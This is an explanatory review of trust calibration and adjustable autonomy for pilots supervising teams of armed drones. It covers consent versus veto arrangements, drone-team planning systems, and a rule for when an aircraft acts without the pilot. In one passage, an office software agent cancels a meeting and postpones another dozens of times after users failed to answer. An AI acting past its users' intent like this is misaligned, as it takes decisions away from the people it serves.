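# Trust and adjustable autonomy in teams of military drones, and the risks of over-trusting them

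## Background: trust, reliance and delegation when one pilot commands several armed drones

An uncrewed combat aerial vehicle (UCAV) is a drone able to carry weapons. Early UCAVs each needed their own crew. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) reported in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* that three people directly controlled the American Predator, with a support staff many times larger. Air forces would like one person to command several aircraft that fly themselves and make some decisions on their own. This person, the remote pilot, may sit in a ground station or in the cockpit of a fighter with the drones flying alongside, as in the US Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme. Ernst and colleagues expect managing such escorts to become a main part of a fighter pilot's job, while ordinary piloting becomes a smaller part.

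Suppose a remote pilot has four UCAVs over contested country. Three are following their planned routes. The fourth detects a vehicle that could be a mobile missile launcher or a fuel lorry, and its software labels the vehicle a launcher. The vehicle will reach a town in about a minute. The pilot can study the sensor picture, leaving the other three aircraft unattended, or accept the label, or give the UCAV authority to act on it. Delegation means handing over a task together with the authority to carry it out, within stated limits. The pilot's decision to delegate depends largely on how accurate the pilot thinks the UCAV's classification is, but the outcome depends on its actual accuracy.

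### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that another agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A pilot who trusts a UCAV expects it to classify a particular kind of vehicle correctly in particular conditions. Reliability is how often the UCAV actually does so. Reliance is the pilot's behaviour in accepting the UCAV's classification or leaving it to act.

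A pilot's reliance on automation can differ from their trust in it. A pilot may trust an automatic function but have no time to set it up, or distrust it but use it anyway because three other aircraft need attention. Lee and See therefore hold that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, and they warn against inferring one from the other.

Calibration is the match between trust and reliability. Over-trust is trust above what the machine's reliability warrants, and under-trust is trust below it. Lee and See add two finer requirements, resolution and specificity. A pilot has poor resolution if their confidence barely changes between a UCAV that is right 60% of the time and one that is right 95% of the time, even if their average confidence is about correct. Specificity means trusting the same UCAV differently for different tasks and conditions, since it may navigate flawlessly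 but classify badly, or classify well at noon but badly in dust.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two behaviours that go with poorly calibrated trust. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting it. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the people who must work with the automation.

A common form of misuse is automation bias, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the pilot follows wrong advice, for example by striking the fuel lorry because the UCAV labelled it a launcher. In an error of omission, the pilot fails to act because no UCAV raised an alert, for example when a real launcher drives past.

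Complacency is the state of mind behind many omissions. Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, quote an older definition of it as "a low index of suspicion". They also describe a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which participants did two flight-simulation tasks by hand while automation handled a third, a monitoring task. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people over-relied on it, whether the figure was 87.5% or 56.25%. When reliability alternated between those two figures every ten minutes, people monitored the automation properly. Participants who had only the monitoring task did not over-rely either. According to Lee and See, repeating the experiment with highly experienced pilots gave the same findings, and in a related study ten minutes of manual control mid-session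 substantially improved people's detection of later failures. This is early evidence for adjustable autonomy, in which the division of decisions between person and machine can change during a mission.

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right or more reliable than the alternative. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and asked whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students saw an automated detector's result only after giving their own answer. At the end, they chose whether a small reward would depend on their own answers or on the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

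Not all of that was under-trust. In one of these experiments, only 23% explained their choice by saying that they trusted the detector less than themselves, and some students thought it fairer to be paid for their own work. The order of events also mattered. In a companion study where the detector's verdict came first, participants tended towards misuse, with an error rate of 27% when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right.

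In war, operators may use automation too little or trust it too much, and neither error looks safe to ignore. Dzindolet and colleagues guessed that disuse would be more likely, because people make an effort when their lives are at stake. They pointed to interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they had turned their automated systems off. The guess was reasonable, but two years after they made it, American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, a case that Kahn and colleagues class as bias towards the machine.

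### Why the pilot has to delegate something

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) uses a model from earlier work by Cummings, in which controlling an aircraft involves three nested loops. The innermost loop keeps the aircraft in stable flight. The middle loop is navigation, which covers routes, arrival times and avoiding threats. The outermost loop is the mission, including what to look at and what to strike. The inner loop is the most critical, and it takes so much attention that a person who must work in it has little left for anything else. Someone commanding several aircraft therefore has to stay mostly in the outer loop and leave the other two to automation.

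A simple formula gives the scale of the problem. Let neglect time (NT) be how long an aircraft can go unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction time (IT) how long the pilot needs to put it right. The number of aircraft one person can handle, the "fan-out", is then

FO = NT / IT + 1.

If a UCAV can operate unattended for three minutes (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of attention, one pilot can manage four of them (the fan-out). An aircraft flown by hand has a neglect time close to zero, so the fan-out is one.

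Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that the formula overestimates the fan-out because it leaves out the time aircraft spend waiting for help. Two may need help at once, or the pilot may not notice that one needs it. These delays add to the interaction time in the formula, and in the example, thirty seconds of delay per interaction cuts the fan-out from four to three. In their simulation, failure to notice accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones.

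In Porat and colleagues' work with experienced military drone operators, five operators who had to check the condition of five aircraft against a paper list took five minutes per aircraft, and about thirteen minutes to trace a fault to its source. With better displays and moderate automation, one operator could monitor the condition of up to 15 aircraft, but no more than three when also managing missions and sensors.

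So a pilot with four UCAVs is already near the edge, and some delegation is unavoidable. What remains open is which decisions go.

### Approval and veto

The level of autonomy is how much the machine is allowed to decide at a given moment. The usual measure is Sheridan and Verplank's ten-step scale, and six of its steps are enough to show the range.

| Level | Who decides | In the mission above |
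|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything | The pilot identifies the vehicle from the sensor picture |
| 4 | The machine suggests one option | The UCAV proposes a strike, and the pilot carries it out or not |
| 5 | The machine acts if the person approves | The UCAV strikes only after the pilot's approval |
| 6 | The machine acts unless the person vetoes in time | The UCAV strikes unless the pilot stops it within, say, 30 seconds |
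| 7 | The machine acts, then informs the person | The pilot learns of the strike afterwards |
| 10 | The machine acts and ignores the person | The pilot has no part in it |

At level 5, which researchers call management by consent, a drone strikes only if the pilot approves. At level 6, management by exception, it strikes unless the pilot vetoes. A human could prevent the strike at either level, but the two differ when the pilot is busy with another aircraft. If the pilot does not answer a request at level 5, the weapon is not released and the likely result is a missed target. At level 6, the same omission can lead to a strike.

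Experiments have not settled whether approval or veto works better. Ruff and colleagues, whose studies Mitchell and colleagues review, first found that approval worked better than both manual control and the veto arrangement for people supervising up to four drones. In a later study they found no difference, apparently because participants under the veto arrangement rarely let the countdown run out. They saw what the computer was about to do and did it themselves. Shortening the countdown raised workload and made performance worse.

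Mitchell and colleagues then gave twelve people four simulated armed drones each, with one of four kinds of computer support. The most automated version armed and fired by itself unless the participant vetoed it within a window of up to 30 seconds. It did best on several measures, but the report's summary warns that it also produced more strikes on targets that participants should have spared. The evidence for this is weak, because only three people used each version, there were eight such strikes in total, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. The fully manual version also seemed to produce more of these strikes than the two intermediate versions.

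### When delegating pays: a worked example

Let *p* be the probability that the UCAV classifies a target correctly, *q* the probability that the pilot does so in the time available, and *t* the pilot's estimate of *p*. If all errors are equally serious, the pilot will delegate when *t* exceeds *q*, and should delegate when *p* exceeds *q*.

If *p* = 0.80, *q* = 0.88 and *t* = 0.95, the pilot delegates because 0.95 is more than 0.88, and this over-trust lowers accuracy from 88% to 80%. Now suppose the pilot must also attend to the other three aircraft, and the pilot's own accuracy falls to 0.70. The pilot still over-trusts the UCAV by the same amount and still delegates, but the over-trust does no harm in this decision because delegating raises accuracy from 70% to 80%.

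Bad calibration does harm only when *q* lies between *p* and *t*. The loss is then the gap between *p* and *q*, however wrong the pilot is about the machine. The same holds for under-trust. With *p* = 0.90, *q* = 0.80 and *t* = 0.70, the pilot keeps the decision and loses ten percentage points. Raising *p* to 0.99 would not help until *t* rose above 0.80. This is a concern because *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few American military research programmes on autonomy or AI study trust directly, and that most effort goes into the machine.

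A belief like *t* = 0.95 is plausible. Dzindolet and colleagues told participants that their detector was imperfect and asked how many mistakes it would make in 200 slides. The average guess was 14, an accuracy of about 93%. The average guess for a human helper was 46 mistakes. Experience corrects such beliefs, though slowly and unevenly. Lee and See report that trust takes time to respond to a fault and to recover, and that an automation's worst behaviour affects trust most. Under-trust can also persist because a pilot who never lets the UCAV act has no chance to see it act well. Having the UCAV propose actions for approval helps, because the pilot can assess its judgement before anything depends on it.

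The model also assumes that the pilot knows *q*, which is doubtful. Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people compare their trust in the aid with their trust in themselves, and that they tend to overrate themselves. Suppose the overloaded pilot estimates their own reliability at 0.90 when it is 0.70, and the UCAV's at 0.85 when it is 0.80. This pilot over-trusts the UCAV but still rejects it, and does ten points worse as a result. *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* cites a small body of research in which trust and self-confidence together, rather than the automation's accuracy, drove people's decisions to use optional automation. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) adds two causes besides misjudged odds. People may not notice that they have a choice, or may knowingly take the worse option, as the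 students who wanted to earn their own reward did.

### When some errors cost more than others

Striking a fuel lorry and letting a launcher escape are both errors, but few commanders would consider them equally serious. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to rely on the UCAV or the pilot, and the pilot also needs to know which errors each makes. Suppose there are 100 vehicles, 50 hostile and 50 harmless, and that the UCAV is 80% accurate and the overloaded pilot 70%. Suppose also that a wrongful strike is ten times as bad as a missed launcher.

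| Who decides | Hostile vehicles missed | Harmless vehicles struck | Total errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCAV alone | 4 | 16 | 20 | 164 |
| Pilot alone | 24 | 6 | 30 | 84 |
| UCAV proposes, pilot approves | about 26 | about 2 | 28 | about 45 |

The UCAV makes fewer errors and does roughly twice the damage. With these figures, the pilot should decide whenever a wrongful strike is more than twice as bad as a miss. If it is less than twice as bad, the UCAV should decide. That could easily be the case in defence against incoming missiles, where a miss may kill the crew.

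The mix of vehicles also matters. If only 10 of the 100 vehicles are hostile and both parties' error rates stay the same, the UCAV's accuracy falls to about 70% and the pilot's rises to about 84%. *p* and *q* have changed places, although neither party has become better or worse at the job. About three in four of the UCAV's "hostile" labels are now wrong. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms like these, which occur when designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare real events are, and which lead people to stop listening to the alarm.

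The last row of the table supports requiring the pilot's approval. It assumes that the UCAV strikes only when it and the pilot both classify the vehicle as hostile, and that their mistakes are independent. The pilot then examines 62 vehicles instead of 100, and there are almost no wrongful strikes, but many launchers are missed. However, a pilot who has already seen the UCAV's label is unlikely to make independent mistakes. If the pilot approves whatever the UCAV proposes, the cost rises back to 164.

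## Systems that let a pilot hand tasks to a team of drones

Before anyone approves or refuses a strike, someone must choose which UCAV searches which road, which one goes back for a second look and which one attacks. A British research group and a German one built systems in which the pilot gives an order to the whole team and software divides the work among the aircraft.

### QinetiQ's self-organising drones

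QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, developed its system in the 2000s with money from the Ministry of Defence. It is a multi-agent system, a set of programs (agents) that each handle part of a job and coordinate with one another. The pilot sets the group a task, such as searching an area and attacking vehicles in it. The agents organise themselves to divide the task among the aircraft, and they reorganise as the mission progresses. QinetiQ's engineers saw the arrangement as a decision-making partnership, and their interface let the operator vary how much autonomy the drones had.

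The first trials used human operators in a simulated environment. FlightGlobal's *Qinetiq will demonstrate MoD-funded programme in 2007* (2006) describes a later flight, in October 2006, in which an operator in the rear cabin of a BAC One-Eleven airliner controlled the aircraft as if it were a drone making a mock attack on a moving ground target. In 2007 control moved to the cockpit of a Tornado fighter flying nearby. The airliner again stood in for one combat drone, with its normal crew aboard for safety, and carried equipment that simulated three more. DefenceTalk, a defence news site, quotes the Tornado's pilot, Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, on the order of events.

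| Stage | What the pilot did | What the drones did |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Ordered a sweep of the area | Located vehicles and sent back images |
| Choice of targets | Classified the vehicles and ranked them | – |
| Check | Ordered a second sweep to look for friendly forces | Flew the sweep |
| Attack | Gave consent | Coordinated the attack and aimed their own weapons |
| Aftermath | – | Swept the area again to assess the damage |

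The agents could reassign tasks among the aircraft, but Blythe set the goals by deciding which vehicles to target and in what order. The drones could not attack without Blythe's consent.

This is level 5 on the scale of autonomy, management by consent, but by Blythe's account a single consent seems to have covered a whole list of targets. If each identification on a list of four has a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is only about 81% (0.95⁴). A pilot who would approve any one of those strikes might reasonably hesitate to approve all four together.

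Blythe said in Flight International's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial* that managing the drones was no harder than operating a sensor such as a targeting pod. This is one test pilot's impression of a planned demonstration against simulated targets. It is encouraging about workload, but it doesn't show what a squadron pilot would do under fire or when a drone made a mistake.

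QinetiQ hoped to see the system in service around 2020, possibly on the Typhoon fighter, but it was still running demonstrations in 2024. In April that year, a crewed BAe 146 testbed gave tasks in flight to a Banshee jet target drone, which flew the mission with several simulated Banshees (Janes, 2024). This time the drone was actually uncrewed, but the aircraft directing it was not a fighter.

### The Munich planner agent

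Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich had tried something close to QinetiQ's arrangement. They put an agent aboard each of up to five simulated drones and let the agents negotiate who would do which part of a mission. In a fast-jet simulator, this much autonomy harmed the pilots' awareness of the situation and their control over the drones, and it made the pilots complacent. In another version, the agents pursued the mission on their own initiative, as the pilot's colleagues, and the team's behaviour became hard for the pilot to understand. Commanding each drone individually avoids both problems but leaves the pilot with most of the coordination.

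The group responded by putting a single planner agent in the cockpit with the pilot. The planner draws up one schedule for all the aircraft, including the pilot's own, and shows it as a timeline with one row per aircraft. Simpler agents aboard the drones carry out the tasks. With each order, the pilot chooses how much to leave to the planner.

| Order given to | What the pilot specifies | What the planner works out |
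|---|---|---|
| The team | The task | Which aircraft does it and when, and any subtasks |
| One aircraft | The task and the aircraft | Where it fits best in that aircraft's schedule |
| A position in the schedule | The task, the aircraft and what comes before and after | The timing |
| A fixed time | The task, the aircraft and the exact start | How to fit everything else around it |

This is adjustable autonomy in a simple form, since the level can change from one order to the next and the pilot does the changing. (In other systems the software can shift decisions between pilot and machine by itself.)

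To deal with the missile launcher from the earlier example, the pilot selects its symbol on the central display and chooses an attack from a menu of actions that suit such a target. The software has already filled in some of the details, based on interviews with German fighter pilots, and the pilot can change them before giving the task to the team.

The planner breaks the attack into a reconnaissance pass, the strike, and a second pass to assess the damage. It rules out aircraft without the right sensor or weapon and looks for the allocation that uses the least time and fuel. Suppose it gives the reconnaissance to UCAV 2 and the strike to UCAV 3. UCAV 2 was due to photograph a bridge at 10:10, and UCAV 4 was to attack the bridge afterwards. The detour delays the photograph by four minutes, so the planner also delays UCAV 4's attack by four minutes. The pilot sees these changes on the timeline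 and can drag a task to another aircraft or time slot. Otherwise, the agent aboard each UCAV plans its route, flies there and carries out the task.

### What eight fighter pilots did with it

The researchers tested the planner with eight experienced German Air Force pilots, four from the Eurofighter and four from the Tornado. Each pilot flew four simulated missions, two using the planner and two building the schedule by hand. The missions included high-value targets to find and attack, and air defence sites that appeared without warning.

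On average, giving an order took 0.9 seconds less with the planner. This average excludes orders that took more than 20 seconds, and many more of those came from manual planning, so it probably understates the benefit. However, the significance test seems to treat more than 400 orders from eight people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The slow orders were mostly ones that affected other tasks, like the detour before the bridge attack, and the planner helped most with these. When a situation needed several aircraft to work together, one order to the team was 9.5 seconds faster on average than a set of individual orders.

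The pilots made three errors when planning by hand and two when using the planner. They took about 180 seconds to find and correct an error by hand and about 20 seconds with the planner, which flagged conflicts directly. Three minutes is a long time to fly with a faulty plan, but five errors are too few for a statistical test.

It is harder to tell whether pilots catch the planner's own errors. The planner distributed 105 tasks from team orders, and three of the pilots moved nine of them to a different aircraft. The researchers took this as a sign that pilots can spot and correct the planner's wrong decisions. That seems generous, because the planner had given all nine tasks to the pilot's own fighter, and the pilots did not want to fly them. Nobody moved any of the 105 tasks from one drone to another. The other 96 allocations may all have been fine, or the pilots may have missed some errors.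 A pilot will notice immediately when the software sends their own aircraft somewhere, but needs some study to notice that UCAV 2 would have been a better choice than UCAV 3.

The same pilots then each flew six missions from take-off to landing, against defences of increasing strength. They completed every mission and never felt overwhelmed. They reported high trust in the drones, and because of that trust they monitored the drones' tasks only minimally. The researchers took the manageable workload as evidence that the human stays in the decision-making process. This is weak evidence, because a pilot who had left everything to the software would not feel overwhelmed either.

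The results also don't show whether the pilots' trust was well calibrated, because the researchers had not built failures into the planner or the drones. They proposed doing so in later studies. Light monitoring is efficient when a machine works, but it led people to miss failures in the 1993 monitoring experiment.

### An experiment with deliberate faults

*Teammates Instead of Tools*, a 2022 paper in *Frontiers in Robotics and AI*, reports an experiment in which the drones made mistakes. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that searched for soldiers along several desert routes. The drones photographed the soldiers, and each soldier had to be labelled friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of the five-minute mission, the participant chose a route free of enemies for a supply convoy. In every mission the drones flew past two soldiers without reporting them. When the drones did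 the labelling, they also got two labels wrong. They were about 92% reliable at each task, and the researchers had told participants to expect about 90%.

All participants flew one mission in each of four conditions. Under "manual", they labelled every photograph themselves. Under "advice", they saw a message with the drone's identification of the target and chose the label from a menu. Under "consent", the drone had already selected a label in the menu, and they confirmed or changed it. Under "veto", the drone labelled and filed the photograph, and they could correct the label afterwards. Despite its name, the "veto" condition had no countdown in which participants could veto a label before the drone filed it, so it corresponds to level 7 of the scale, not level 6.

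| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correct | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Wrong routes chosen (of 41) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto did significantly better than manual and advice on accuracy, workload and distress. There was no statistically significant difference between consent and veto, or between manual and advice.

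The gap between advice and consent is surprising, because the drones gave the same information with the same accuracy in both. Participants had one less thing to select under consent. The paper also points to the wording. The advice message told participants what the drone "thinks", which may have invited doubt, while the consent message told them what it had "marked". Switching from advice to consent was a small change to the menu, but it raised accuracy by four percentage points and cut the workload score by almost seven points.

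However, as the level of autonomy rose, participants left a larger share of the drones' wrong labels uncorrected, with the largest share under veto. They also found fewer of the targets the drones had missed under veto than in any other condition, including manual. Total accuracy still rose, perhaps because the drones' labels prevented more of the participants' own errors than they introduced. Whether that is a good exchange depends on which errors remain, and in a strike mission those could include the most serious ones.

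The paper recommends consent as the best balance. The case for consent over veto rests more on the uncorrected mistakes than on the route choices, since participants chose only seven wrong routes in 164 missions. The participants were also not pilots; their average age was 24, and more than half had never operated a drone.

Trust ratings hardly differed between the conditions, even though behaviour did. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance, but the measurement has problems. The researchers also counted how often participants took photographs themselves, as a sign of distrust, and the count was highest in the advice condition. But people labelling everything by hand had little time to take photographs, so a low count may not mean they trusted the drones. More seriously, the researchers excluded six people because their trust ratings or photograph counts were far from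 the average. These may have been the people who trusted the drones far too much or far too little.

### What the pilot stops seeing

Participants in that experiment could open each photograph and check its label, but a pilot who gives an order to a whole team can check less. A pilot who tells UCAV 3 to photograph a bridge at 10:10 knows which aircraft will be where, and why. If the pilot gives the order to the team instead, the planner's timeline shows the same assignment, but not the rejected alternatives or the assumptions behind the plan.

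The Munich researchers expected two kinds of mistake from their planner. It may produce a valid plan that is not what the pilot meant, or its model of the mission may lack a restriction or contain a wrong one. A pilot can often spot the first kind from the timeline. A missing restriction is worse because the timeline may not reveal it. If UCAV 4 must not attack the bridge until a friendly patrol has crossed it, but nobody has entered this into the system, the planner has no conflict to flag and the timeline looks orderly.

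Team orders also make it harder for a pilot to learn which members to trust. Suppose a successful strike on the launcher requires UCAV 2 to classify it correctly (80% likely), the planner to choose a suitable aircraft (99%) and UCAV 3 to hit it (95%). If these are independent, the order succeeds about 75% of the time. A pilot who sees only the outcomes could trust the team exactly as much as its record warrants and still misjudge every member. The pilot may conclude that the team is mediocre and take back the scheduling as well, which was nearly flawless, or may be satisfied with the team and never discover that most of the failures come from UCAV 2's classifications.

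Delegation goes furthest with swarms. The Munich design treats a swarm, perhaps ten or more simple drones, as a single member of the team. An intermediary program, the "swarm avatar", turns the pilot's order into settings for the swarm's algorithms. Pilots needed about as much effort to delegate to and monitor a team with a swarm as one without. This is possible because the pilot receives no information about individual drones. Earlier work by Coppin and Legras supports limiting the pilot's control, as it found that swarms performed worse when people intervened in them directly. But a pilot who did notice a faulty drone could do little except recall or redirect the whole swarm.

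Team orders are still reasonable, since delegation is meant to hide detail, and pilots who kept all the detail took three minutes to find their own errors. But the danger seems to lie in complex situations involving several aircraft, where the plan was hardest to check and the Munich pilots used team orders 81% of the time. For single tasks, they usually specified both the aircraft and the task's position in its schedule, although the planner could have chosen for them.

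### Newer cockpit designs

More recent designs are meant to restore some of the missing information to the display without restoring the workload. In *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments*, Dudek and Schulte continue the Munich work and consider what a drone should report at each stage of a task. Before the task starts, the pilot should see the drone's planned sequence of actions. During the task, the pilot should see its current action, perhaps with the reason for it, and be told if its chances of success change. Afterwards, the drone should report whether it succeeded and what resources it used.

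The description beforehand is probably the most valuable of these for a team order, because it lets the pilot catch a misunderstanding before any aircraft acts on it. Dudek and Schulte also include success criteria in the definition of a task. This helps with calibration, since a pilot cannot judge how reliably a drone does a job without knowing what counts as having done it. They built their drones' decision-making from behaviour trees, which are branching sets of explicit rules, so that the software can report which rule it is following. They doubt that a pilot remains in meaningful control if algorithms that nobody can interpret make the decisions.

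*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, describes a display that shows a pilot complete missions proposed by planning software. Fighter pilots helped decide what it should show. The top line gives a plan's expected success rate. Below it are two bars, one for how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and one for risk. Icons below the bars cover matters such as timing or danger to the drones. Each icon is grey when there is no problem and turns yellow or red as conditions worsen. Selecting an icon brings up the details.

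The main example is an attack on an airfield with eight drones. An air defence system appears near the runway, the current plan's success rate drops, and the software proposes plans A and B. The pilot sees the current plan and both alternatives side by side, and the map shows which drone would attack which target under each new plan. One plan might have more success against the targets, while the other might lose fewer drones. That choice depends on what the commander is willing to lose, so the software cannot make it alone.

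Unlike a single timeline, this shows the pilot at least one alternative, but it also adds scores that the pilot could over-trust. In one illustration, a plan that meets 60% of its objectives at 80% risk has an expected success rate of 40%, which equals the average of 60 and 20 (100 minus the risk). By this calculation, a plan that met only 30% of its objectives at 50% risk would also score 40%. A pilot in a hurry who read only the expected success rate could not tell that the first plan was riskier but met more of its objectives.

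A grey icon also means only that the software has found no problem. If UCAV 2 has mistaken a missile launcher for a fuel lorry, the plan's risk score will be too low and the icon for danger to the drones may stay grey. In earlier studies of similar displays, airline and drone pilots identified abnormal states accurately, but the displays showed those states. Ernst and colleagues have not yet tested the new design with fighter pilots.

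## Rules for deciding when the aircraft acts and when it asks the pilot

A UCAV may ask for the pilot's consent while the pilot is busy with another aircraft. At level 5 of the autonomy scale it waits until the pilot replies, and at level 6 it acts when a countdown ends. The scale doesn't specify how long the countdown should be, or whether a launcher one minute from a town should get the same countdown as a parked lorry. Some researchers have tried to calculate the answer from how well the pilot and the aircraft each make decisions, how soon the pilot is likely to reply and how much harm the delay would do.

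### Asking, waiting and taking the decision back

One such method came from office software. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, describe the Electric Elves, a system that their research group used in 2000. Each user had a software agent called Friday, which handled tasks such as telling colleagues that its user would be late for a meeting. The stakes were low, but the problem was similar to that of a drone with a remote pilot. The user usually knew better than the software but might not answer, and other people were waiting.

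In an early version, Friday learned from examples when to ask its user, and then waited indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. One copy of Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not answered in time. Another postponed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

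The researchers replaced the fixed limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that ends when somebody makes the decision.

| Step | In the office | For a UCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a person and wait for a set time | Ask the user whether they will attend | Ask the pilot whether the vehicle is a launcher |
| Buy time | Postpone the meeting by 15 minutes | Fly another orbit and keep the vehicle in view |
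| Ask someone else | Ask the team leader | Ask a second operator |
| Act | Tell colleagues that the user is not coming | Act on the UCAV's own classification |

The software compares the expected values of possible sequences. To calculate them, it needs the quality of each party's decisions, the chance of an answer by any given moment, the harm caused by delay, and the drawbacks and benefits of gaining more time. Decision quality reflects both how often errors happen and how serious they are.

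No single sequence of control transfers is best in every situation. Scerri and colleagues generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers and found that the best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When delay did little harm, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. If the harm from delay rose quickly, the best strategy was usually to give that party a brief chance to decide and then take the decision back.

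Ten people used the new version heavily for about seven months, during which it monitored nearly 700 meetings. It never repeated the earlier version's serious mistakes. However, some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Similarly, a pilot who knows that a UCAV will act after 15 seconds may answer at 14 seconds, even if they aren't ready to decide.

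### How long to wait

In a simple strategy, the UCAV asks the pilot, waits until time *T* and then acts. Suppose the pilot answers at a constant rate λ, so that λ = 0.05 per second means a 5% chance of an answer in each second and an average wait of 20 seconds. Let Qh be the quality of the pilot's decision, Qa the quality of the UCAV's, and w(t) the total cost of having waited until time t. The expected value of the strategy is

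EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ λe^(−λt) [Qh − w(t)] dt + e^(−λT) [Qa − w(T)].

The integral covers the cases in which the pilot answers before *T*, and the last term covers those in which the UCAV has to decide. Scerri and colleagues note that differentiating such an equation gives the best moment to transfer control. Here the derivative is

e^(−λT) [λ(Qh − Qa) − w′(T)],

where w′ is the rate at which the cost of waiting is rising. The factor in front is always positive, so the UCAV should keep waiting while

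λ(Qh − Qa) > w′(t).

The left side is the expected benefit of waiting another second, which is the chance that the pilot answers in that second multiplied by how much better the pilot's decision would be. The right side is the loss from waiting that second.

Suppose λ = 0.05, Qh = 1.0, Qa = 0.7 and w(t) = 0.0005t². Then λ(Qh − Qa) is 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, and w′(t) is 0.001t, so the two are equal at 15 seconds. The probability that the pilot has answered by then is 1 − e^(−0.75), or about 0.53.

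Suppose the designer wrongly sets Qa at 0.9. The left side falls to 0.005, the UCAV waits only 5 seconds, and the probability that the pilot has answered by then falls to 0.22. The table compares this setting with others. Its last column is the average quality of the decision minus the penalty for waiting, given that the UCAV's true quality is 0.7.

| What the software does | Waiting time | Chance that the pilot decides | Average value |
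|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct Qa, 0.7 | 15 s | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Over-trusts the UCAV, Qa = 0.9 | 5 s | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Under-trusts the UCAV, Qa = 0.5 | 25 s | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Acts at once | 0 s | 0 | 0.70 |
| Waits for as long as it takes | No limit | 1 | 0.60 |

The over-trust in the second row is the designer's. The error is in the software, so a pilot who trusts the UCAV exactly as much as it deserves may still lose the chance to decide. Under-trust of the same size does about half as much harm in this example, though the formula leaves out the pilot's extra work in handling more requests. Waiting indefinitely for the pilot is the worst policy in the table, even though the pilot then makes all the decisions and makes them perfectly.

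The result also depends on the shape of the cost curve. Suppose each second of delay adds a steady 0.01 to the cost. If Qa is 0.7, another second of waiting is always worth more than 0.01, so the UCAV should wait indefinitely, but if Qa is 0.9, it is never worth that much and the UCAV should not ask at all. The same error of 0.2 in Qa that shortened the wait by ten seconds in the first example now removes the pilot from the decision completely.

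The pilot's workload also affects how long the UCAV waits. If a busy pilot takes 50 seconds to answer on average instead of 20, λ falls to 0.02, the UCAV waits 6 seconds, and the pilot has an 11% chance of answering in time. The rule therefore takes decisions away sooner when the pilot is busier. That is the right result if the numbers are right, but several UCAVs asking at once will each slow the pilot's answers to the others. Scerri and colleagues treated each decision in isolation and left this problem for later work.

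I would be more worried about the constant rate.

The rule assumes that a pilot is no more likely to answer in the fifteenth second than in the first. Scerri and colleagues found this a reasonable approximation for office workers moving around a building. But a pilot who has studied a sensor picture for 14 seconds is probably close to an answer, and the rule would take the decision away just then. The Electric Elves system partly solved this problem by letting users ask for more time.

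The UCAV can also give the pilot more time to answer by flying another orbit. Suppose 15 seconds have passed without an answer, and another orbit would delay the cost curve by 10 seconds. The UCAV can then wait until 25 seconds, which raises the pilot's overall chance of deciding from 0.53 to 0.71. With these figures, the orbit is worth flying if it costs less than about 0.04 on the same scale. Extra time is most useful when the chance of an answer is moderate, because a pilot who answers quickly does not need it and one who is out of contact will not use it.

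### Keeping the decision to fire out of the calculation

Under the stopping rule, the aircraft is always justified in acting without the pilot if delay would be harmful enough. Designers can exclude decisions to fire from any such rule, because law or policy requires it or out of caution.

After users asked for more control over their agents, Scerri and colleagues let them forbid an action in given circumstances. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. The software rules out strategies that break a prohibition, then compares the rest by expected value. If the prohibitions leave no permitted action in some situation, the software also avoids earlier steps that could lead to that situation.

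For a UCAV, the forbidden action would be releasing a weapon without the pilot's approval. A strategy for dealing with the missile launcher would then have to end in something else, such as following the vehicle, letting it go or asking a second operator. As a result, some launchers will escape while the pilot is busy.

The exclusion covers only weapon release. The stopping rule could still determine which vehicle the UCAV follows, or when it switches to another. Over-trust in those decisions affects which targets reach the pilot for approval.

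### Estimating the pilot's trust during a mission

The stopping rule depends on how quickly the pilot answers, but not on what the pilot thinks of the UCAV. Other algorithms estimate the pilot's trust and change the machine's behaviour in response.

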